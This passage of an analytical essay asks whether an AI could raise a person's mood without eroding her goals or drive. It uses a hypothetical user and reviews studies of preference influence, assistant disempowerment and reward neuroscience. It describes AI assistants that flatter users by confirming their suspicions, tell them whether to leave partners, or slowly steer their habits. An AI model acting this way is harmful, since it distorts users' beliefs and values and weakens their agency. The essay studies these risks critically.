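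Carroll and colleagues point out that one can change the story behind such an example, without changing any of its numbers, so that an influence that seemed sinister becomes welcome. The numbers alone therefore aren't always enough to determine which objective is right. They also acknowledge that their reward functions assign value to events and include no explicit way to evaluate a change from one reward function to another. The view that the formation of desires must be protected is a claim about those changes.

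### Compared with what?

All these proposals need a baseline, an account of how Ana's desires would have developed if the AI had acted properly. The simplest choice is her desires on the day the AI arrived. This would work for a while, but a fixed baseline would treat later changes in her desires as damage even when they came from learning. For somebody who started out lonely or bigoted, it would also protect the wrong desires.

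The other obvious baseline is how she would have changed without the AI, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. It allows for growing up and getting tired of things. But it treats whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable, so if Ana was about to take up gambling, an AI that interested her in something else would count as interfering. It is also hard to define the AI's absence when she talks to it every day, because if she asks whether to ring a friend and it says nothing, its silence is still a kind of answer. Once her friends and her employer use such systems too, there may be no life without AI influence left to compare hers with.

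*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) shows what it would involve to demand that the AI have no influence on Ana at all. It defines an agent's plasticity as how far its observations can shape its actions, and proves that this equals the empowerment of its surroundings over it. The result concerns agents in general, and the measure tracks actions, not desires. Still, if nothing around Ana had any power over what she did, she could never act on anything she learned. The measure also doesn't show which influences she should accept, because it records how strongly her behaviour depends on what she observes, and a good argument and a trick might score the same.

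Teaching, therapy and friendship all change what people want, and hardly anyone thinks that makes them wrong. It may be better to look at how Ana came to have her desires than to compare them with the ones she would otherwise have had.

| What changes her desires | Works through her reasons or experience? | Would still work if she knew how? | Did she agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend takes her sailing until she loves it | yes | yes | nobody asked |
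| Her school gives her a taste for history | yes | yes | no, she was seven |
| A doctor prescribes an antidepressant | no | yes | yes |
| An AI repeats only her friends' unkind remarks | yes, on slanted evidence | no | no |
| An AI removes her goals | no | yes | no |

None of the three columns is enough by itself. Requiring agreement would forbid most friendships and all schools, requiring reasons or experience would forbid the antidepressant, and requiring only openness would permit goal removal. A better rule combines them. An influence that bypasses a person's reasons and experience needs her agreement, and one that works through them must still work if she knows about it. This rule permits the first three cases and forbids the last two, and applying it doesn't require knowing what Ana should want or how she would otherwise have turned out.

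The rule has its own difficulties. An AI that is good at persuasion might be good at getting people to agree. It might also tell Ana only true things, openly, but mention the cold weather every evening at about six. No single remark would break the rule, yet after a year she might have stopped going out. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and colleagues argue that people have no biological or psychological defences against this sort of gradual loss, and that designers should separate preserving human agency from satisfying human intentions before they optimise anything. In their scheme, the AI estimates how an action will affect a person's future agency before taking it.

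Looking forward in this way avoids having to work out what Ana would be like if she had never met the AI. But it requires a good deal of trust in AI systems, because Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to make these estimates. Like a target built on the general capacity to form desires, this approach might also let an AI remove Ana's wishes one at a time.

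The view also doesn't help someone who loses her desires through bad luck. If an illness had taken away Ana's interest in her friends, nobody would have wronged her, and an AI that only refrained from interfering with her desires would not try to restore it. If the rule about agreement applied, the AI might even be forbidden to treat her, since by then she would see no reason to accept treatment. Most people would want a friend to try to persuade her.

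### What current assistants do to people's judgement

Researchers have begun to look for such influence in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Their idea of disempowerment, which is close to Raz's independence condition, covers people who come to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. They say this can happen to someone whose capacities are intact.

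A transcript seldom reveals a person's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. Severe potential to distort beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the assistant enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

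Distorted value judgements are the closest thing to goal removal in the study by Sharma and colleagues. In the severe cases, people repeatedly asked the assistant whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and it gave verdicts and told them to leave. The researchers found no conversation in which this had demonstrably changed someone's values. But their method relies on signs such as regret within the same conversation, and someone whose values really had changed would feel no regret, so the method would probably miss such a change. For beliefs, where acting on a falsehood also counted as a sign, they found actual distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users continued to hold the false beliefs.

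Users didn't seem to mind conversations that could disempower them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which someone had adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had acted or judged in ways that went against their values, and those conversations often included regret. We would expect this pattern if people judge an influence by the beliefs it has left them with, and it makes approval a poor training signal for anyone who wants to protect how those beliefs form. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, on 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers. The model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

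Among conversations that users rated, the rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed, or may have become more willing to confide in the assistant. They also examined each conversation in isolation and had no comparison group, so the study can't show what these users would have believed without Claude.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in all. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues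 took skipping as a sign of giving up. People who had used the assistant skipped 20% of the final problems and solved 57%, while the control group skipped 11% and solved 74%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their first trial. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the assistant could help weak participants meet that threshold. The second trial instead tested people before the assistant was available, and kept 585 of them. The difference in solving rates shrank but remained statistically significant, at 71% with the assistant and 77% without, while the difference in skipping rates, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant. Among assisted participants, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers skipped 13% of the time, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted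 quick answers may already have been more inclined to give up.

This is fairly good evidence that fifteen minutes with an assistant can make people worse at a task immediately afterwards, and weaker evidence that it makes them less willing to try. Participants could still work on each problem, so if some of them really did stop trying, their case is closer to loss of drive than to goal removal. Fifteen minutes of fractions also provides little evidence about whether years with an assistant would change what people want to do with an evening.

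## Can mood be raised without taking motive away?

Several of the arguments above depend on the comparison case, in which Ana's mood rises and her evenings stay as they were, but that case may be impossible. If lasting happiness always reduces motive, any AI that lastingly cheers people up will also make them more idle, and a rule against changing people's motives would amount to a rule against cheering them up.

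### Pearce's gradients

David Pearce has argued for thirty years that mood can be raised without taking motive away. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He wants to raise the whole range of feeling, so that the worst evening of the year is better than the best one is now, while some evenings still feel better than others. In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), he calls this a life based on "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". He thinks people could instead choose to feel ecstatic about nothing in particular, which he compares to the life of a rat that presses a lever for days to stimulate its own brain, but he regards this as one possibility among many and doesn't want it for everyone.

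The idea is that feelings guide people through their differences, so the general level can rise without any loss of guidance. A standard formula for choice shows how this could work. Let u(a) be how good option a feels to Ana, and suppose she picks it with probability

P(a) = exp(s · u(a)) / Σ exp(s · u(b))

where the sum runs over all her options and s is her sensitivity, meaning how strongly a difference in feeling drives her choice. On an evening when she feels like company, let seeing friends be worth 3 and everything else 1, with s equal to 1. She then sees her friends 71% of the time. If the AI adds 10 to every option, each term in the formula grows by the same factor, the factor cancels out, and she still sees them 71% of the time.

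Other changes would raise her mood as much but lead her to behave differently. The numbers are invented, and every row describes an evening when she would once have wanted company.

| What the AI does | Sees friends | Stays in the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 10% |
| Makes everything feel 10 better | 71% | 10% |
| Does the same, but halves the differences | 48% | 17% |
| Makes everything feel equally wonderful | 25% | 25% |
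| Makes everything feel 10 better, but leaving the chair costs 5 in effort | 5% | 94% |

When everything feels equally wonderful, Ana chooses at random under the formula. In practice, going out always takes some trouble, and she would have no reason to take it, so the result is something like goal removal. In the last row, loss of drive, company still feels best to her, but she stays in. Pearce's proposal is the second row, and its feasibility depends on whether anything can raise the level of mood in a real brain without changing the differences between options or the effort.

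Pearce accepts that something would be lost if wellbeing never varied. On his website, HedWeb (2026), he writes that feelings would then no longer work as signals, and that people might have to hand that job to AI that feels nothing. He mentions this as one option for the future. In Ana's case, an AI would decide when the boat needs varnish, because she would no longer mind either way.

He also tells Joy that raising a person's hedonic set-point, the level their mood keeps returning to, needn't change their values, relationships or preferences. Soon after, he admits that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and that in practice the change would transform life beyond our imagination. The comparison case works only if the homely story is true.

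Pearce's evidence for it in 1995 was uneven. In the early 1950s, doctors at an American sanatorium gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients, and after a few weeks many felt exceptionally happy. Their doctors talked of "dancing in the aisles". Most of the patients hadn't been depressed beforehand, and Pearce says that relief at getting well doesn't explain their happiness. But he describes no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of it was relief at learning they would live.

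Pearce's other argument is about dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others. He says that enhancing its function strengthens people's motivation and widens the range of things they find worth doing. He associates mania with enhanced dopamine function, and mania shows that people can be in very high spirits and still be strongly motivated. But manic people may also stop sleeping, spend recklessly and develop grandiose beliefs about themselves, and they find it hard to see that anything is wrong. If an AI made Ana manic, she would leave her chair often, but the mania could harm her in these ways.

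### The rats and the second bar

The usual evidence that bliss destroys motive comes from rats. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) studied hungry rats with electrodes in either the septal area or the hypothalamus. The rats could press a bar for food, but only for a limited time each day. When a second bar delivered brain stimulation, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed it at the expense of food, to the point of starvation. The food bar worked throughout, so eating still met the definition of an open option.

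Hunger seems to have made the stimulation bar more attractive, though this looks like goal removal, as if stimulation had abolished the wish to eat. The animals have plenty of drive, but all of it is directed at stimulation. According to *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate when the current came on would also press at a high rate to receive it, and depriving animals of food often made them press much more. Pearce tells Joy that rats that haven't eaten for days will refuse to cross an electrified grid to reach food but will cross it to stimulate themselves.

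The time limit matters too. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported in 1964 that rats able to stimulate themselves at any hour still ate enough to keep up their weight. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had to choose between food and stimulation within a short session, and they too often chose stimulation. Their case is neither goal removal nor loss of drive. Ana, by contrast, has no rival pursuit taking up the evenings she used to spend with her friends, and nothing about her chair is hard work.

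Drugs can have a similar effect. *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on Pearce's website, describes rats and monkeys with unlimited cocaine doing almost nothing else, losing up to 40% of their body weight and dying within a month, whereas animals on heroin still eat and sleep. Yet even cocaine doesn't always remove an animal's other wants. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), virtually all the rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to an injection of cocaine. They still preferred it after their cocaine intake had escalated, and when getting it took more work. Several rats that had at first strongly preferred the cocaine lever switched to the sweet water.

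### The woman with the dial

People can also become compulsive about stimulating their own brains. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She controlled the current herself, and it gave her erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces part of the report.

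She still had access to her family and a bathroom. At times she begged someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. She wouldn't have asked for limits if she had stopped wanting anything else. This puts her closer to loss of drive than to goal removal, though a stronger desire held her back, whereas Ana simply fails to get started.

Her mood was nothing like Ana's. In the last two years described, her compulsion came with attacks of anxiety, a feeling of being detached from herself, bouts of compulsive drinking and "virtually complete inactivity". An AI that aimed at her happiness over those two years would have counted the electrode as a failure. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, and one patient is enough to show this. *Wirehead Hedonism* claims that only depressed or deeply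 unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. Her case can't test that claim, because she was in chronic pain and may well have been depressed or deeply unhappy herself.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has proposed that reward consists of two processes that usually work together. Wanting makes a reward attractive and drives its pursuit. Liking is the pleasure of getting it. This distinction could explain how something can drive an animal to starvation, or a woman to an ulcerated finger, and leave her miserable. Animals can't describe their feelings, so Berridge measures liking by filming their faces. Rats given something sweet lick their lips and stick out their tongues, much as human babies do, and they gape at something bitter.

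Berridge and Valenstein used this method in 1991 on rats that ate whenever a current stimulated their hypothalamus. If the current made the rats eat by making food taste better, they should have licked their lips more. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust at the taste. So at least some so-called pleasure centres may produce wanting with little pleasure, and the starving rats may never have been blissful.

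Animals can also lose the motive to seek a reward while still preferring it. Zhou and Palmiter (1995), in *Dopamine-Deficient Mice Are Severely Hypoactive, Adipsic, and Aphagic*, altered the genes of mice so that their dopamine cells could no longer make dopamine. A few weeks after birth the mice barely moved and stopped feeding, and without treatment they starved with food beside them. Within minutes of an injection of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, they became more active and ate more than ordinary mice, and with continued treatment they grew almost normally. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that such mice still preferred sweetened water to plain water when they had no dopamine.

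Berridge and Terry Robinson found much the same in rats. After a toxin had destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain, the animals no longer fed themselves but still made the usual faces at a sweet taste.

These animals come closer to loss of drive than anything described so far, since they still prefer sugar but don't go and get it. The match is imperfect because a mouse that hardly moves may be unable to walk to the food. Lehrer's sugar balls raised the same problem of whether an action nobody starts was ever possible. We also don't know what mood the mice were in, because licking their lips at sugar shows a few seconds of pleasure, which is little evidence of day-to-day contentment.

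Smaller changes in dopamine affect effort. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 review, raising or lowering an animal's dopamine doesn't change which food it prefers when the food is free. When the preferred food takes work to get, more dopamine makes the animal work harder for it. In the table of Ana's evenings, this corresponds to changing how hard it is for her to leave the chair, but not how much she would enjoy the company.

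*Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards* (Peciña, Berridge and colleagues, 2003) reports that mice with extra dopamine between their nerve cells ran to a sweet reward more readily than normal mice but showed no extra pleasure in eating it. Raising dopamine may therefore strengthen motive, as Pearce says, without doing much for happiness. Pearce accepts on his website that dopamine isn't the brain's pleasure chemical. He associates pleasure more directly with opioids, the family of substances that includes heroin and the brain's own endorphins, and says that activating one type of opioid receptor in a particular region "induces emotionally self-sufficient bliss".

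That phrase should alarm anyone worried about Ana. The lotus provided bliss that needs nothing else, and a substance that increased liking and made wanting unnecessary could well keep her in her chair. But the separation of liking from wanting also makes the comparison case more plausible. If pleasure and pursuit depend on partly different processes, an AI could in principle raise one and leave the other unchanged, or raise both. Berridge's distinction counts against any general law that happiness reduces motive, but it doesn't help predict which combination a particular treatment will produce.

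### Hands on the lawnmower

Auto-activation deficit is the human condition that most resembles loss of drive. It can follow damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, deep structures that help turn intentions into actions. Patients seldom start anything on their own, but they act almost normally when prompted. In one reported case, a man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move.

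In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Schmidt, Pessiglione and colleagues compared thirteen of these patients with thirteen unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease. Everyone squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, they were told how hard to squeeze. In the other, squeezing harder won them a larger share of the money on offer, and the amount on offer varied from trial to trial. The patients followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's group did. But when money was at stake, they squeezed about as hard for small sums as for large ones, unlike the Parkinson's group.

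The experimenters also measured how much people's skin sweated when they saw the sum, as a sign of emotional response, and found no difference between the two groups. The money seems to have produced an emotional response in the patients but had no effect on their hands, as one would expect if they could still value an outcome but valuing it no longer led them to act.

Ana's loss of drive is perhaps more clear-cut than that of these patients. She still wishes she had gone out, whereas people with auto-activation deficit often report that, left to themselves, they think about nothing much. Some of them may lose the wish to act as well as the ability to get started. They are also generally neither sad nor especially happy. Their condition shows that people can lose drive while keeping their abilities and some of their values, but it isn't a case of people losing drive because a treatment made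 them happy.

If an AI told Ana at six o'clock to get her coat, she would go. Prompting her this way seems like an easy remedy, but if the AI did it every evening, it would be deciding how she spends her evenings.

### Three weeks on escitalopram

Doctors most often alter mood with antidepressants, and some patients say the drugs flatten good feelings along with bad ones, an effect clinicians call emotional blunting. Because these patients were already depressed, it is hard to separate the effects of the drug from those of the illness. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, avoided this problem by testing 66 healthy people aged 18 to 45. For an average of 26 days, 32 took 20 mg a day of escitalopram, which raises levels of the chemical messenger serotonin, and 34 took a placebo. Neither the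 participants nor the researchers knew who was taking which.

The volunteers then did a large battery of tests. The groups didn't differ significantly on attention, memory, self-control or social judgement, but they did differ in reinforcement sensitivity, which is how much past rewards and penalties influence a person's next choice. Reinforcement sensitivity acts much like s in the formula for Ana's evenings, where lowering s has the same effect as shrinking the differences between the options.

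In one of the two tasks that showed this reduced sensitivity, participants learned which option usually paid off, and the rule reversed partway through. The groups did not differ on ordinary measures such as the number of errors. The difference appeared when Langley and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each trial, which estimated that sensitivity was 2.77 lower in the escitalopram group (90% interval 0.40 to 5.29 lower).

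The other task had two steps. A person's first choice usually led to one place and occasionally to another, and they might win something on arrival. The drug group was less likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win. The averages are a reason to interpret this result cautiously.

| What happened last time | Placebo repeats the choice | Escitalopram repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual place, won | 91% | 92% |
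| Unusual place, won | 88% | 81% |
| Usual place, didn't win | 73% | 74% |
| Unusual place, didn't win | 88% | 87% |

Nearly all of the difference is in the second row. Someone who wins after an unlikely turn should often switch, because the other first choice usually leads to where they won. Slightly better planning could therefore also explain the drug group's behaviour in that row. Langley and colleagues found no significant difference in planning between the groups, and their interpretation may well be right, but the result is a difference of seven percentage points in one kind of trial.

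The most important result for Ana is that the questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups in depressive symptoms or anxiety. The only significant difference was in sexual function, where people on escitalopram reported more difficulty reaching orgasm. The drug seems to have reduced the differences that guide choice without raising mood, which is the reverse of what Pearce wants. Langley and colleagues suggest that this reduction may help explain blunting in patients, but they note that a drug that restores normal function in depressed people may act differently in people who are well. The blinding was imperfect, since about half of the escitalopram group guessed correctly that they were taking it, while 16% of the placebo group wrongly thought they were.

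*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) reports brain scans of 64 healthy volunteers who took the same dose or a placebo for at least three weeks. Most of them were probably also in the earlier study, which had promised to report its scans separately, so this can't count as an independent replication. The drug reduced learning from punishment, which Langley and colleagues hadn't found in their own task. On reward trials it reduced activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain. If a drug made Ana less responsive to bad outcomes, she might take the boat out as often as ever, and in worse weather.

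*Exploring the effects of depression and treatment of depression in reinforcement learning*, a 2013 commentary, reviews experiments in which citalopram, a close relative of escitalopram, reduced the brain's response to rewarding stimuli. Reboxetine, an antidepressant that acts on noradrenaline instead of serotonin, didn't. Duloxetine, which acts on both, can increase activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. Brain activity is only a rough guide to how somebody will spend an evening, but it doesn't seem that every drug that treats low mood causes blunting. None of these drug findings is a case of goal removal or loss of drive. They most closely match the row in the table of Ana's evenings where the differences shrink.

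### Happy people and the housework

If good moods made people idle, that ought to show in ordinary life. For *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016), Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues used a French phone app that asked people at random moments how they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. More than 60,000 people took part, and the analysis covers the 28,212 who answered at least two questionnaires in a row within twelve hours. It tests whether people's mood at one moment predicts what they are doing a few hours later.

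People's mood predicted what they did later for 15 of the 25 activities Taquet and colleagues studied. After a bad mood, people were more likely to do things that cheered them up. With each 10-point fall in mood, the odds of later doing sport rose by about 13%, of going out into nature by 9% and of chatting by 7%. After a good mood, they were more likely to do useful or dull things. With each 10-point rise, the odds of working rose by about 5% and of doing housework by nearly 4%. For example, an average person who was very happy on a Sunday morning had a 5.64% chance of cleaning her flat that afternoon, against 4.43% if she had been very unhappy.

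So within the ordinary range of mood, happy people still do things, including things they don't enjoy. But the pattern doesn't quite match the comparison case, because some of people's reasons for seeing friends come from feeling low. Suppose the associations were causal and permanent, and an AI raised Ana's mood by 30 points. If seeing friends responds to mood as chatting does, she would see them on about 21% of evenings instead of 25%. Resting, the listed activity most like sitting in a chair, became slightly more common after good moods. On the same assumptions, her evenings in the chair would rise from 25% to about 27%, still far below 94%.

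The researchers say that only experiments could establish whether mood causes these choices, and they suggest sending people cheering or depressing messages and recording what they do next. For working and housework, the time of day and day of the week predicted behaviour better than mood did. A later study by Quoidbach, Sugitani and colleagues, *From affect to action*, asked 245 Japanese and 229 American adults to reconstruct the previous day. It extends the question beyond France but doesn't settle the direction of cause either.

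As an example of lasting good mood, Pearce points to Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom he regards as a rare natural case of a high set-point. Habib and colleagues (2019) described her in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations and pain insensitivity*. She came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that is usually very painful. She lacks a piece of DNA in a gene the researchers named FAAH-OUT, which lies next to the gene for the enzyme FAAH. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also carries a variant that weakens the enzyme, and her blood has a high level of anandamide.

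She scored 0 out of 21 for anxiety and 0 out of 27 for depression on standard questionnaires. She also reported lifelong memory lapses, such as losing her train of thought mid-sentence, and she often burned or cut herself without noticing. Still, she led an active life, working as a teacher and raising children. Her case fits neither goal removal nor loss of drive, and is the best available human evidence that unusually low distress can last a lifetime without an obvious loss of motive.

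It isn't strong evidence. A questionnaire on which the best score is 0 can't distinguish someone who is never depressed from someone who is blissful. Habib and colleagues were investigating pain and didn't test her motivation. Pearce asks for systematic study of people like her, partly to look for problems that aren't obvious. The memory lapses may be one of them, because an AI protecting her options ought to care if she forgets what she set out to do.

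### From damaged brains to an engineered mood

Put together, the findings leave a gap exactly where Ana is.

| Who | Mood | Motive | Nearest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routtenberg and Lindy's rats | unknown | strong, and all for one bar | neither |
| Portenoy and colleagues' patient | pleasure, with later attacks of anxiety | captured by the stimulator | loss of drive, loosely |
| Mice without dopamine | unknown, but they still prefer sugar | almost none | loss of drive |
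| People with auto-activation deficit | mostly flat | present when somebody prompts them | loss of drive |
| Healthy people on escitalopram | no measured change | slightly less guided by reward | neither |
| Taquet and colleagues' app users | ordinary ups and downs | shifts between pleasant and useful things | neither |
| Jo Cameron | hardly any anxiety or depression | no obvious loss | neither |

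None of these cases combines a lasting rise in mood with a loss of motive, and none is a clear case of goal removal. The lack of clear goal removal is easy to explain, because a rat can't tell an experimenter that it has lost interest in something, and a person who stops caring about boats usually doesn't see a neurologist about it. People often lose interests without brain damage, so the lack of laboratory cases is poor evidence that goal removal is difficult.

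The lesions and the mutant mice are much better evidence of what is possible than of what a mood treatment would do. If a toxin or a stroke can stop an animal or a person from acting while leaving their likes partly intact, then nothing in the brain's design ties liking and acting together, and an AI with finer tools could presumably separate them more cleanly. But the mice lacked dopamine throughout their brains for their whole lives, and nobody would do that to a person as a mood treatment.

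Evidence from normal moods comes from healthy people living their own lives, and it concerns mood itself, which is what an AI would be trying to change. But it covers only shifts of a few hours within a familiar range. Nobody using the app had spent ten years at 100 out of 100, and a relationship that holds across ordinary moods may not hold there. The effect Taquet and colleagues found would also be harder to sustain without bad moods, since those led people to play sport.

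A drug may not be able to reproduce the effects of Jo Cameron's mutation. Drug companies had already tried to copy them by blocking the FAAH enzyme, but Huggins and colleagues (2012) found that one such drug raised anandamide as intended and still relieved the pain of arthritic knees no better than a placebo. Cameron's body has had a lifetime to adjust to its chemistry, and she may have other unusual genes. Since the drug didn't reproduce her insensitivity to pain, there is no reason to assume that it would reproduce both her cheerfulness and her energy.

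An AI would also be choosing among treatments, which none of these studies tested. Suppose it has a hundred ways to raise Ana's mood by the same amount, and twenty of them also reduce her drive. If it only has to raise her mood and keep her options open, it will use one of the twenty whenever that is easiest. The difference between citalopram and duloxetine suggests that real treatments vary in this way, so an AI might not use a harmless method even if one exists.

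Researchers can test for some of the damage. Schmidt and colleagues' hand-grip test would probably reveal loss of drive, because Ana would squeeze no harder for ten pounds than for ten pence. But after goal removal she would squeeze as hard as anyone, provided she still had a use for money, so the test would not detect the damage.
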